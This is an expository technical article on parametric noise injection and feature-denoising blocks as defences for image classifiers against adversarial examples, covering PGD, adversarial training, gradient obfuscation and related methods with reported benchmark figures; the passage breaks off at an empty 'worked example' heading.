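# Parametric noise injection and feature denoising as defences against adversarial examples

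## Adversarial examples and the ways of attacking a classifier

Parametric noise injection and feature denoising, both from late 2018, defend image classifiers against adversarial examples by changing the inside of the neural network rather than the incoming image. An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong. The change can be too small for a person to notice, and the classifier may still give its wrong answer with high confidence. The US standards agency NIST lists this kind of attack, which it calls "evasion", among the main attacks on machine learning, and describes the technology as still vulnerable.

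A digital colour image usually stores each pixel as three values, for red, green and blue, each a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change an attacker may make, and here it nearly always applies to each of those values separately. With a budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 can become anything from 112 to 128, a shift of up to about 3% of the full range. With 16/255, it can become anything from 104 to 136, a shift of up to about 6%. Some papers write the same budgets as ε = 8 and ε = 16, or as 0.031 and 0.063. The experiments on parametric noise injection mainly used 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of 32×32-pixel images in ten classes. Those on feature denoising used 16/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and 1,000 classes.

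*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) uses a weighted sum to explain why a 3% shift in an image's values can matter. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. If an attacker moves every value by 8/255, or about 0.03, in whichever direction raises the sum, the total rises by about 96 times the size of an average weight. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. Neural networks are not weighted sums, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same attack to work.

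### Following the gradient

An attacker who knows the network can find the damaging directions with the same calculus that trained it. Let $L(\theta, x, y)$ be the loss, a number that grows as the network with weights $\theta$ gives less probability to the correct label $y$ of an image $x$. Training changes $\theta$ to bring the loss down. The attacker leaves $\theta$ alone and changes $x$ to push the loss up. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, does so in one step:

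$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives the direction in which to change each pixel value to raise the loss. The sign function keeps this direction but discards the magnitude, so every value moves by the whole budget.

One big step is crude, because the gradient changes along the way. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient at each:

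$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{\varepsilon}\Big(x^t + a\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

Here $a$ is the step size, and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ moves any value more than ε from the original to the edge of the permitted range. The attack usually starts from a random point within this range. PGD-10 is PGD with ten steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the runs ended at many different points with very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. Both teams discussed here used PGD as their main attack.

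The extra steps make PGD a much stronger attack than FGSM. In the preprint of *Parametric Noise Injection*, Rakin, He and Fan (2018) tested a small undefended network, ResNet-20, that classified 92.1% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 14.1% under FGSM at 8/255 and to 0.0% under seven steps of PGD.

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly, 92.1% in this case. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on some of the images where this one failed. For example, one of the defended networks that Mądry and colleagues trained scored 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD-7 and 45.8% under PGD-20, all at the same budget.

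Attacks also differ in their goal. An untargeted attack succeeds if the network returns any wrong label, while a targeted attack succeeds only if it returns a wrong label the attacker has chosen, so PGD decreases the loss for that label instead of increasing the loss for the true one. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so untargeted attacks are easier and robustness to them is harder to claim. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, still preferred targeted attacks on ImageNet, where confusing two similar dog breeds is hardly a serious error.

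The choice between targeted and untargeted attacks makes the published numbers for the two defences hard to compare. The tests of parametric noise injection used untargeted PGD, while *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2018) used attacks that steered each image towards a randomly chosen class. Any wrong label counted as an error in those tests, but an attack aimed at a random class out of 1,000 does not search for the nearest wrong class.

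### Adversarial training and its price

The most successful general defence has been to train on the attacks themselves. Adversarial training, in the form that Mądry and colleagues gave it, looks for weights that solve a min-max problem:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the perturbation $\delta$ within the budget that raises the loss most. The outer minimum is ordinary training on the resulting images. In practice, for each batch of images, the trainer runs PGD against the current network, then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. This takes a lot of computation. Xie and colleagues ran 30 PGD steps before every weight update and needed about 52 hours on 128 graphics processors to train one ResNet-152, a network with 152 layers.

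Defences that take less computation than adversarial training with PGD tend to work less well. Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples with larger perturbation budgets resisted FGSM but remained defenceless against PGD. Adding random noise to the pixels works even less well. In an early experiment on handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues measured an error rate on FGSM examples of 89.4% for an undefended network and 17.9% after adversarial training. Training with random pixel noise of the same maximum size left the error at 86.2%. This result does not refute parametric noise injection, which adds noise elsewhere and combines it with adversarial training, but it is a reason to ask what the noise contributes.

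Adversarial training also lowers accuracy on clean images. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues' network reached 95.2% with ordinary training and 87.3% with adversarial training. On ImageNet, at the larger budget, the accuracy of Xie and colleagues' ResNet-152 fell from 78.9% to 62.3%.

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2018) presents a toy problem in which a robust classifier must lose some clean accuracy. The label is +1 or −1, and one feature equals the label 95% of the time. There are also, say, 10,000 weak features, each a random number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of only 0.03 in the direction of the label. Individually they are almost useless, but their average has a standard deviation of 0.01, so it has the correct sign more than 99% of the time, and an ordinarily trained classifier will use it. An attacker who can shift every feature by 0.06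 can move the weak features' mean from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes their average wrong more than 99% of the time. The same shift can't change the sign of the strong feature, which is always +1 or −1. A classifier that uses only the strong feature therefore scores 95% with or without the attacker, but gives up the last few points of clean accuracy.

Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 99% on this toy distribution has robust accuracy of at most 19%. Real images may not follow that distribution, but the team saw a similar trade-off between clean and robust accuracy in linear classifiers of handwritten digits. They also found that adversarial training can raise clean accuracy when training images are scarce.

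*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits the error under attack into natural error, on images the network gets wrong even without an attack, and boundary error, on images it gets right but that lie close enough to a decision boundary for the attacker to push them across. For the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues under PGD-20, natural error is 12.7 percentage points and boundary error is 41.5. A new component can reduce either one, so a gain in robust accuracy may come partly from a gain in clean accuracy, which is another reason to report the two together.

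### The right comparison

Both defences are added to adversarial training, which by itself raises robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from about zero to 40 or 50%. Measuring the effect of either defence therefore requires a comparison with a network that had the same adversarial training but lacks the defence.

On ImageNet, under PGD-10 at 16/255, Xie and colleagues' network with denoising blocks reached 55.7% accuracy, compared with 27.9% for the best earlier result. Their adversarially trained ResNet-152 without the blocks scored 52.5%, so the blocks account for 3.2 points of the improvement. The other 24.6 points come from everything else that differed between the two systems, including the base network and the way the team carried out adversarial training.

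Adding another defence to adversarial training can also make a network less robust. Thermometer encoding, a defence from 2018, replaces each pixel value with a string of ones and zeros, through which gradients do not pass. Its designers combined it with adversarial training and reported 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues devised an attack that replaced the encoding with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, and accuracy fell to 30%, below the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieves alone. They argued that the encoding had forced the designers to train against a weak attack, so the network could not adapt to a strong one. They also tested PixelDefend, which cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it, and found that it added nothing to an adversarially trained network.

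### What the attacker can see

*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes four kinds of access an attacker can have to the target. Three of these are "black-box" settings, in which the network's weights stay hidden.

| Access | What the attacker sees | How the attacker finds a perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| White-box | The architecture, weights, gradients and defence mechanism | Runs PGD or a similar attack directly on the target |
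| Transfer | Nothing from inside the target, but usually its training data | Builds adversarial examples on a substitute model and applies them to the target |
| Score-based | The class probabilities that the target returns for each query | Estimates the gradient from how the scores respond to small changes in the image |
| Decision-based | Only the predicted label for each query | Moves along the boundary between right and wrong labels, looking for a point near the original image |

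Transfer attacks work because different networks often make the same mistakes, but the strength of an attack depends heavily on the substitute network. The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues scored 50.0% under white-box PGD-7. It scored 64.2% when the same attack was run on an independently trained copy, and 86.0%, barely below its clean accuracy, when the substitute was ordinarily trained. A defender who ran only that last test would overestimate the network's robustness. Attackers who query the target are instead limited by the number of queries they can make.

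When a defence is randomised, a white-box attacker knows the distribution of the random numbers but not the values that the network will draw when it classifies the image.

### When gradients mislead

A white-box attacker can do everything a black-box attacker can, so white-box attacks should do at least as much damage. When they do less, something is probably wrong with the gradients, and Athalye and colleagues list this as one of five warning signs of gradient obfuscation. A defence that obfuscates gradients appears robust because its gradients do not lead the attack to the adversarial examples that still exist within the budget. The gradients may be missing or wrong, as with thermometer encoding; they may vanish or explode in a very deep computation; or they may be random. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found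 that seven relied on obfuscation. They broke six of those completely and one partly.

Randomness is the variety that matters for parametric noise injection. If a network draws new noise on every run, a gradient from one run reflects that run's noise as well as the image, and a step that works against one draw may fail against the next. The usual remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many draws before each attack step. With $\eta$ for the random numbers and $k$ for the number of draws:

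$$\nabla_x \,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[L(\theta, \eta, x, y)\big] \;\approx\; \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(\theta, \eta_i, x, y)$$

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, invented EOT for physical objects seen from random viewpoints, and used it to print a plastic turtle that a classifier labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Averaging gradients over random draws also works when the randomness is in a network's weights or activations. Against one defence that randomly switches off parts of a network, ten draws per step were enough to reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at 8/255; its designers had tested it only with a single gradient step. The averaging requires more computation: PGD-10 with ten draws per step needs 100 gradients instead of ten. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False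 Sense of Security*, say that gradient obfuscation is often the main source of robustness in defences that inject noise.

### The two proposals

He, Rakin and Fan (2019) presented parametric noise injection (PNI) at the Conference on Computer Vision and Pattern Recognition (CVPR). PNI adds Gaussian noise to a network's weights or activations, both in training and in use. Adversarial training sets the noise strength separately for each layer.

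Xie and colleagues presented feature denoising at the same conference. Their method adds blocks that filter a network's feature maps, the grids of values that its convolutional layers produce for an image. They train these blocks jointly with the rest of the network, using adversarial training.

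## How parametric noise injection works

In its default form, PNI replaces each weight $v_i$ in a layer with a noisy version, which Rakin and colleagues define as

$$\tilde v_i = v_i + \alpha\,\eta_i, \qquad \eta_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of all the numbers $v_i$ in the same layer, and the noise coefficient $\alpha$ is a single learned number for the whole layer. Every weight gets its own random draw $\eta_i$, and every run of the network uses new draws. (The preprint's printed formula for $\sigma$ omits the square on each deviation from the mean. Taken literally it would always give zero, but the surrounding text makes clear that $\sigma$ is the ordinary standard deviation.)

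Suppose a layer's weights have a standard deviation of 0.1 and $\alpha$ is 0.146, the value training produced for the first layer of ResNet-20. The noise then has a standard deviation of 0.0146, so a weight of 0.2 will fall between about 0.185 and 0.215 on roughly two runs in three.

Because the noise is proportional to $\sigma$, multiplying all of a layer's weights by ten also multiplies the noise by ten. Training therefore can't make the noise negligible by enlarging the weights, though it can by shrinking $\alpha$. ResNet-20 has 20 layers with weights, so PNI adds 20 learned coefficients to a network with about 270,000 parameters. Rakin and colleagues preferred one coefficient per layer to one per weight because they worried that so many coefficients would over-parameterise the network and might not converge.

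### Learning the noise strength

Training adjusts $\alpha$ by gradient descent, in the same way as the weights. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \alpha} = \sum_i \eta_i \,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde v_i}$$

The draws $\eta_i$ count as constants here. If a draw pushes the weights in directions that raise the loss, the sum is positive and the update lowers $\alpha$, whereas a draw that reduces the loss makes the update raise $\alpha$. A single draw gives little information about the best noise level, so how $\alpha$ changes over training depends on the average over many batches.

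Every $\alpha$ starts at 0.25. Rakin and colleagues exempted it from weight decay, the common practice of pulling each parameter slightly towards zero at every update, because weight decay would shrink the noise. They also changed the loss. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training uses only the loss on adversarial images, whereas PNI gives equal weight to clean and adversarial images:

$$L_{\text{ens}} = 0.5\,L(x) + 0.5\,L(x_{\text{adv}})$$

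The noise stays on during both the PGD attack and the computation of this combined loss, and each update changes the weights and the 20 coefficients together. According to the preprint, PGD attacks the label the network predicts for the clean image rather than the true label. This is a precaution against "label leaking", in which the network learns to infer the correct label from the perturbation.

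### Why the noise tends to vanish

Without adversarial training, $\alpha$ falls almost to zero. Rakin and colleagues attribute this to overfitting: a network without noise can fit its training images more closely. They give no derivation, but a short one is possible with Stein's lemma, a standard identity for Gaussian variables. For a smooth function $g$, it states that $\mathbb{E}[\eta\,g(\eta)] = \sigma^2\,\mathbb{E}[g'(\eta)]$. Here $g$ is the gradient $\partial L/\partial \tilde v_i$, which changes with $\eta_i$ at the rate $\alpha\,\partial^2 L/\partial \tilde v_i^2$. With $\sigma$ held fixed,

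$$\frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[L]}{d\alpha} = \sum_i \mathbb{E}\!\left[\eta_i\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial \tilde v_i}\right] = \alpha\,\sigma^2 \sum_i \mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial \tilde v_i^2}\right]$$

The second derivatives measure how the loss curves as each weight changes. Near a minimum the loss curves upward, so random steps away from the minimum raise it on average. The right-hand side is then positive for any positive $\alpha$, and gradient descent lowers $\alpha$. The slope is also proportional to $\alpha$, as it is with weight decay. Exempting $\alpha$ from weight decay therefore removes one pull towards zero but leaves another, which comes from the loss itself. (The derivation treats the loss as smooth, which is only approximately true of networks whose units have a kink in their response.)

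Liu, Cheng and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Robust Neural Networks via Random Self-ensemble*, found the same curvature term in a defence with fixed-strength noise. They approximated the average loss of a noisy network as the loss without noise plus $\sigma^2/2$ times the sum of the second derivatives. If the noise level is fixed, training can reduce the extra term only by finding weights where the loss is less curved. This is one way noise regularises a network, which means discouraging it from fitting the training data too closely. With a learned $\alpha$, training can reduce the term more easily by turning the noise down.

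Rakin and colleagues trained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 with noise on the weights in three ways. Robust accuracy here is accuracy under PGD-7 at 8/255.

| Training | α in the first five layers | α in the other 15 layers | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.003, 0.002, 0.004, 0.002, 0.004 | 0.001 to 0.009 | 92.1% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, with noise off during the attack | 0.004, 0.005, 0.004, 0.001, 5.856 | 0.000 to 0.006 | 71.0% | 18.1% |
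| Adversarial, with noise on during the attack | 0.146, 0.081, 0.049, 0.097, 0.771 | 0.001 to 0.033 | 84.9% | 45.9% |

Ordinary training reduced the noise in every layer to less than 1% of the spread of the weights, and the network was as defenceless as one without PNI. When adversarial training was done with the noise off during the attack, 19 coefficients collapsed and the other rose to 5.856, making the noise in that layer nearly six times as large as the spread of its weights. Rakin and colleagues suspect that the gradient exploded. This network scored much lower than the 39.1% achieved by adversarial training without PNI.

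PNI's designers recommend the version produced by keeping the noise on during the attack. Even in that version, $\alpha$ ended above its starting value of 0.25 in only one layer, the fifth. In 15 of the 20 layers, the noise was at most about 3% of the spread of the weights. PNI can in principle give each layer a suitable amount of noise, but in this network it mostly added heavy noise to the fifth layer and a little to the four before it. The network may have tolerated so much noise in one layer because a ResNet's shortcuts carry signals around each pair of layers.

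### What adversarial training changes

In the preprint, Rakin and colleagues describe learning $\alpha$ as a min-max game. More noise strengthens the defence but lowers accuracy on clean images, while less noise leaves the network vulnerable, so $\alpha$ should settle at an equilibrium. This explains why a designer would want some noise. It is less clear how gradient descent reaches that equilibrium, because the curvature argument also applies to adversarial images. Once PGD has produced an image, it stays fixed during the update. Training on that image can push $\alpha$ up only if the loss curves downward on average, so that random changes to the weights make the image less harmful.

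PGD builds each adversarial example against particular draws of the noise, and the training update then uses a new draw. Some examples may well work best on weights close to those PGD attacked. If so, more noise will make them fail more often, so the adversarial loss will fall as $\alpha$ rises, and training will raise $\alpha$.

If so, training may reward noise for weakening the attack rather than for making the network harder to fool. This is an inference from the method, and Rakin and colleagues did not measure the effect. In the run with the noise off during the attack, PGD fitted its examples to the exact noise-free weights. The results give the inference only mixed support, because one coefficient grew very large but the other 19 collapsed. A better test would average the training attack over many noise draws at each step and check whether $\alpha$ still stayed above zero.

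### Weights, activations or input

The same formula works for any set of numbers in the network. PNI-W adds noise to the weights, and PNI-A adds it to the activations, either where they leave a layer or where they enter the next one. Noise can also be added to the input pixels alone. In a convolutional layer, one draw of weight noise affects every position in an image in the same way, because the layer applies the same weights at each position, while activation noise is independent at each position.

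In Rakin and colleagues' comparison on ResNet-20, noise on the weights gave the highest robust accuracy, 45.9%. Noise on the layers' outputs gave 43.8%, on their inputs 43.6%, and on the pixels alone 43.3%. Adding activation noise to weight noise lowered robust accuracy to between 43.6% and 43.8%. Clean accuracy stayed between 84.3% and 85.2% throughout.

The result for pixels is surprising because Goodfellow and colleagues had found that training with random pixel noise gave almost no protection. When combined with adversarial training, pixel noise with one learned coefficient came within three points of weight noise with 20 learned coefficients. Whatever causes the measured benefit, most of it therefore doesn't require noise in the network's inner layers.

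Rakin and colleagues say that the advantage of weight noise is hard to explain fully, but they offer an intuition based on two older regularisation methods. Dropout randomly switches off units during training, while DropConnect randomly switches off the connections between them. DropConnect is the more general method because there are many more connections than units. Rakin and colleagues see weight noise as a similar generalisation of activation noise.

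PNI's developers also regard the method as a whole as a form of regularisation. They argue that training with noise makes a network less sensitive to small changes, and that adversarial training sets the amount of noise. To distinguish regularisation from gradient obfuscation, they propose that a true regulariser should raise robust accuracy without lowering clean accuracy. This test is weak, because noise could make an attacker's gradients unreliable and still be too small to cause many mistakes on clean images. PNI also differs from dropout, a regulariser that normally operates only in training, because its noise stays on when the network is in use. With the noise switched off, a network trained with PNI resists PGD less well than one trained without PNI.

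### Earlier defences with noise of a chosen strength

PNI's closest predecessor is Liu and colleagues' random self-ensemble, which adds Gaussian noise before every convolutional layer during both training and inference. For images with pixel values from 0 to 1, they chose a standard deviation of 0.2 before the first layer and 0.1 before the others. To classify an image, the defence runs the network several times and averages the class probabilities. Liu and colleagues used 50 runs in their main tests but found that about ten were enough. The network must be trained with the noise, because accuracy on clean images fell to about 20% when they added it only at inference.

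Random self-ensemble doesn't use adversarial training, so it trains about ten times faster than the defence of Mądry and colleagues. Liu and colleagues tested it with a Carlini–Wagner attack that took its randomness into account. This attack balances success against the overall size of the change, rather than working within a fixed limit per pixel. At one moderate setting on CIFAR-10, the defended network kept 86.1% accuracy, compared with 47.9% for the next best defence tested and 8.9% for an undefended network. The defence does less well against PGD, with an accuracy that Rakin and colleagues list as 40%.

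PixelDP, which Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) presented in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, needs only one layer of noise and calculates its strength from a formula. The idea comes from differential privacy, a way of adding noise to database queries so that changing one record barely affects the probabilities of the possible answers. PixelDP treats the pixels as the records. For Gaussian noise, the standard deviation is

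$$\sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}\;\frac{\Delta\,B}{\epsilon_{\text{DP}}}$$

Here $B$ is the attack size that the designer wants to resist, and $\Delta$ is the most that the layers before the noise can magnify a change in the image. The parameters $\epsilon_{\text{DP}}$ and $\delta$ set how strict the privacy guarantee is. Lecuyer and colleagues used $B = 0.1$, $\Delta = 1$, $\epsilon_{\text{DP}} = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$ in one CIFAR-10 network, which gives a $\sigma$ of about 0.25.

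The guarantee holds through all later layers, so PixelDP can certify some predictions. It runs the network repeatedly, typically about 300 times, and estimates the average score of each class. If the top class leads by a large enough margin, no attack up to a stated size can change the prediction, apart from a small chance of error in the estimate. PNI offers no such proof. Lecuyer and colleagues also held $\Delta$ fixed, because training would otherwise make the layers before the noise magnify their signals until the noise no longer mattered. PNI scales its noise with the size of the weights, so training can't make the noise negligible just by enlarging them, but it can still do so by shrinking the learned noise coefficient.

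PixelDP's certificates cover small attacks. With $B = 0.1$, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 95.5% to 87.0%, and PixelDP could certify about 60% of test images as correct against attacks of that size. An attack's size here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all of the image's values. An attack that moves all 3,072 values by 8/255 has a size of about 1.74, which is 17 times as large. Against per-pixel attacks, Lecuyer and colleagues' PixelDP network scored eight percentage points lower than Mądry and colleagues' network at a budget of 0.01, and 0% compared with 22% at 0.06.

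### Does learning the strength help?

Rakin and colleagues argued that finding good noise levels by hand is extremely difficult, and proposed using learned coefficients instead. *Analysis of Random Perturbations for Robust Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) later cast doubt on this. It combined adversarial training with hand-tuned noise on the input and feature maps, and the result beat PNI-W in most cases. Learning the strength of that noise as PNI does usually reduced it too far and made the network much less robust.

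In *Learn2Perturb*, Jeddi, Shafiee and colleagues (2020) also wrote that PNI's noise shrinks during training and that adversarial training only partly prevents this. Their main change is to add a loss term that favours larger noise. For a noise strength $\theta$, the term is proportional to $-\sqrt{\theta}$, so it pushes $\theta$ up most strongly when $\theta$ is close to zero. The term's influence fades during training. *Learn2Perturb* also gives each value in a feature map its own noise strength and alternates between updating these strengths and updating the network's weights.

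On ResNet-20, Jeddi and colleagues reported 51.1% accuracy under PGD-7 for Learn2Perturb, compared with 45.9% for PNI. Clean accuracy was 83.6%, compared with 84.9% for PNI. They also tried a version in which only the extra term changed the noise, with no gradient from the classification loss. It still reached 50.2% under PGD, although clean accuracy fell to 81.2%. Noise that grew without feedback from the network's errors therefore gave nearly all of the robustness, and the feedback mainly improved clean accuracy. The comparison with PNI is less direct, because Learn2Perturb adds its noise to activations and differs in several other ways.

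Zheltonozhskii, Baskin and colleagues (2020), in *Colored Noise Injection for Training Adversarially Robust Neural Networks*, kept PNI's training scheme but let the noise on different weights be correlated. Their noise has the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \Lambda + VV^{\top}$$

where $\Lambda$ is diagonal and gives each weight independent noise, as in PNI. The matrix $V$ has one row per weight and, in their main experiments, five columns. On each run, the network draws five extra random numbers, and each of them shifts many weights at once in a learned pattern. With no columns in $V$, the method reduces to PNI.

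On ResNet-20, the correlated noise raised accuracy under PGD-7 from 46.1% to 48.8% but lowered clean accuracy from 82.8% to 78.5%. (The 82.8% is from Zheltonozhskii and colleagues' own run of PNI, which did not reproduce PNI's reported gain in clean accuracy.) On WideResNet-28-4, a wider network, the noise raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 53.3% to 55.8% and hardly changed clean accuracy. It also grew much stronger than on ResNet-20, which slowed training badly, and Zheltonozhskii and colleagues had to add weight decay to $V$ to limit it. Learned noise therefore doesn't always shrink, and its final strength seems to depend heavily on the network.

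*Weight-Covariance Alignment for Adversarially Robust Neural Networks* (2020) also uses correlated noise, but only on the activations that enter the final classification layer. An extra term in its loss encourages that layer's weights to align with the directions in which the noise is strongest. Without this term, training would tend to turn the weights away from those directions, because a classifier makes fewer mistakes on its training images when the noise affects its output less.

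## How feature-denoising blocks work

Unlike parametric noise injection, which adds noise inside a network, feature denoising filters noise out of the network's feature maps. The theory is that an attack on the pixels has already made those maps noisy.

### Noise in the feature maps

Xie and colleagues based this theory on visualised feature maps. They gave a ResNet-50 trained on ordinary images a photograph of a digital clock and a copy that PGD had altered within a budget of 16/255. The network labelled the copy a space heater. In a feature map from the middle of the network, the original photograph produced high values mostly on its informative parts, while the altered copy also produced them across irrelevant regions. Other pairs of images showed a similar pattern.

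The perturbation budget limits changes to the pixels but not to the features. Xie and colleagues argue that each layer amplifies the disturbance until false activations overwhelm the true ones. They found this noise easy to see but hard to measure, because adding a denoising block and retraining a network tends to change the scale of all its features, which makes noise levels hard to compare between networks.

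Other researchers have measured related effects within single networks. Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017), in *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, divided the change in a layer's features by the size of the features themselves:

$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(x') - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}$$

Here $f_l(x)$ is the output of layer $l$ for the clean image $x$, and $x'$ is the altered image. Averaged over 30 adversarial images, this ratio grew through the network, and at the top it was far larger than for images with random noise.

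Bai, Zeng and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Channel-wise Activation Suppressing*, examined the 512 channels in the second-to-last layer of two CIFAR-10 networks. Adversarial examples produced stronger activations than clean images did and, in ResNet-18, often activated channels that clean images of the same class rarely used. Adversarial training largely removed the difference in strength, but some of the rarely used channels still responded to adversarial examples. Xie and colleagues add their blocks to adversarially trained networks, so the blocks may have less noise to filter than the pictures of the clock suggest.

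Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, used sparse autoencoders, auxiliary networks that break activations down into many patterns, or features, only a few of which are active at once. They found that PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351 in the last stage of an ImageNet ResNet-18, but only from 62 to 76 in the stage that corresponds to Xie and colleagues' pictures.

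A large change in the last stage is expected because the network calculates its label from those features, so a successful attack has to alter them. These measurements support the claim that small changes to pixels grow into large changes to features, but they don't show that the large changes resemble noise that a filter can remove.

### Filter, convolution, addition

A denoising block takes the feature maps from one layer and returns maps of the same size. At each position $i$ in the grid there is a feature vector $x_i$, with one number per channel. The block calculates

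$$z_i = x_i + W y_i$$

in three steps. A filter first turns the features $x$ into a smoothed version $y$. A 1×1 convolution then multiplies the vector at every position by the same learned matrix $W$, which mixes the channels but not the positions. Finally, the block adds the result to its original input.

The last two steps are there because filters remove signal along with noise. Averaging a position with its neighbours weakens a false activation, but it also blurs edges and can erase an object that covers only one or two positions. The addition keeps the original features available to later layers, and training adjusts $W$ to set how much of the filtered version to mix in. In experiments, removing the convolution lowered accuracy under attack, and removing the addition made training fail.

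The addition also preserves the noise, since $x_i$ passes through unchanged. The block can reduce the noise relative to the signal by strengthening the signal, or cancel some of the noise if $W y_i$ has the opposite sign. Xie and colleagues published pictures in which the filter suppresses much of the noise, but these show the feature maps immediately after the filter, not after the convolution and the addition.

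The design comes from *Non-local Neural Networks* (Wang, Girshick and colleagues, 2017), which used similar blocks to recognise human actions in videos. To examine what such blocks learn, Tao, Du and colleagues later trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 with one, two or three of them (*Nonlocal Neural Networks, Nonlocal Diffusion and Nonlocal Modeling*, 2018). They calculated the eigenvalues of the symmetric parts of the learned weight matrices. Most were negative, including the largest in magnitude, which means the blocks mainly subtracted the averaged features from their input.

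Subtracting a smoothed copy of a picture from the original tends to sharpen the picture. Tao and colleagues didn't use adversarial training, so Xie and colleagues' blocks may have learned something different. Still, a block that contains a smoothing filter doesn't necessarily smooth its input overall.

### Four filters

The filter that did best in Xie and colleagues' tests, non-local means, was originally a method for removing noise from photographs. *Non-Local Means Denoising* (Buades, Coll and Morel, 2011) describes how it replaces the colour of each pixel with an average of the colours of similar pixels, which may be anywhere in the image. If 100 pixels share the same true colour and have independent random noise, averaging them cuts the noise by a factor of ten and leaves the colour intact. An attacker's noise isn't independent from pixel to pixel, so this guarantee doesn't apply to it.

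Applied to feature maps, non-local means calculates

$$y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_{j \in \mathcal{L}} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of all positions, $f$ measures how similar two feature vectors are, and $C(x)$ sets the overall scale. Xie and colleagues tried two versions:

$$\text{Gaussian:}\quad f(x_i,x_j) = e^{\theta(x_i)^{\top}\phi(x_j)/\sqrt{d}}, \qquad C(x) = \sum_{j \in \mathcal{L}} f(x_i,x_j)$$

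$$\text{Dot product:}\quad f(x_i,x_j) = x_i^{\top}x_j, \qquad C(x) = N$$

Here $\theta$ and $\phi$ are learned 1×1 convolutions, $d$ is the number of channels and $N$ is the number of positions. The Gaussian weights sum to one, so $y_i$ is a weighted average. The dot-product weights generally don't sum to one, but the dot-product version has no parameters to learn.

The Gaussian version is almost the same calculation as self-attention, the central operation in transformer networks. In self-attention, a network compares a "query" vector from one word with a "key" vector from every word, which gives a score for each pair. A softmax then turns the scores into weights by taking the exponential of each and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, and the network uses these weights to average information from all the words. In the denoising filter, $\theta(x_i)$ is the query, $\phi(x_j)$ is the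 key, and positions in an image take the place of words.

Self-attention also multiplies each vector by another learned matrix before averaging. Xie and colleagues omit this step and average the features themselves, so each channel of the output still corresponds to the same channel of the input.

Wang and colleagues found that the softmax made little difference on videos. Adding one block with the softmax raised accuracy from 71.8% to 72.7%, while adding one dot-product block, which has no softmax, raised it to 72.9%. Xie and colleagues likewise found the Gaussian version, which uses the softmax, only marginally better than the dot-product version against adversarial examples.

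The other three filters use only the positions close to $i$. With $\Omega(i)$ for the 3×3 patch around it, they are:

$$\text{Bilateral:}\quad y_i = \frac{1}{C(x)} \sum_{j \in \Omega(i)} f(x_i, x_j)\, x_j$$

$$\text{Mean:}\quad y_i = \frac{1}{9} \sum_{j \in \Omega(i)} x_j$$

$$\text{Median:}\quad y_{i,c} = \mathrm{median}\{x_{j,c} : j \in \Omega(i)\}$$

The bilateral filter is non-local means restricted to the patch, with the same two choices of $f$. The mean filter gives all nine positions equal weight. The median filter works on each channel $c$ separately. (The formula in the paper has $x_i$ inside the braces, where $x_j$ must be meant.)

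Suppose one channel has the value 9 at the centre of a 3×3 patch and 0 everywhere else. The mean filter reduces the centre to 1 and spreads the rest over the neighbours, while the median filter reduces it to 0. Median filters therefore remove isolated spikes well, but they also remove genuine details that occupy a single position.

### A worked example

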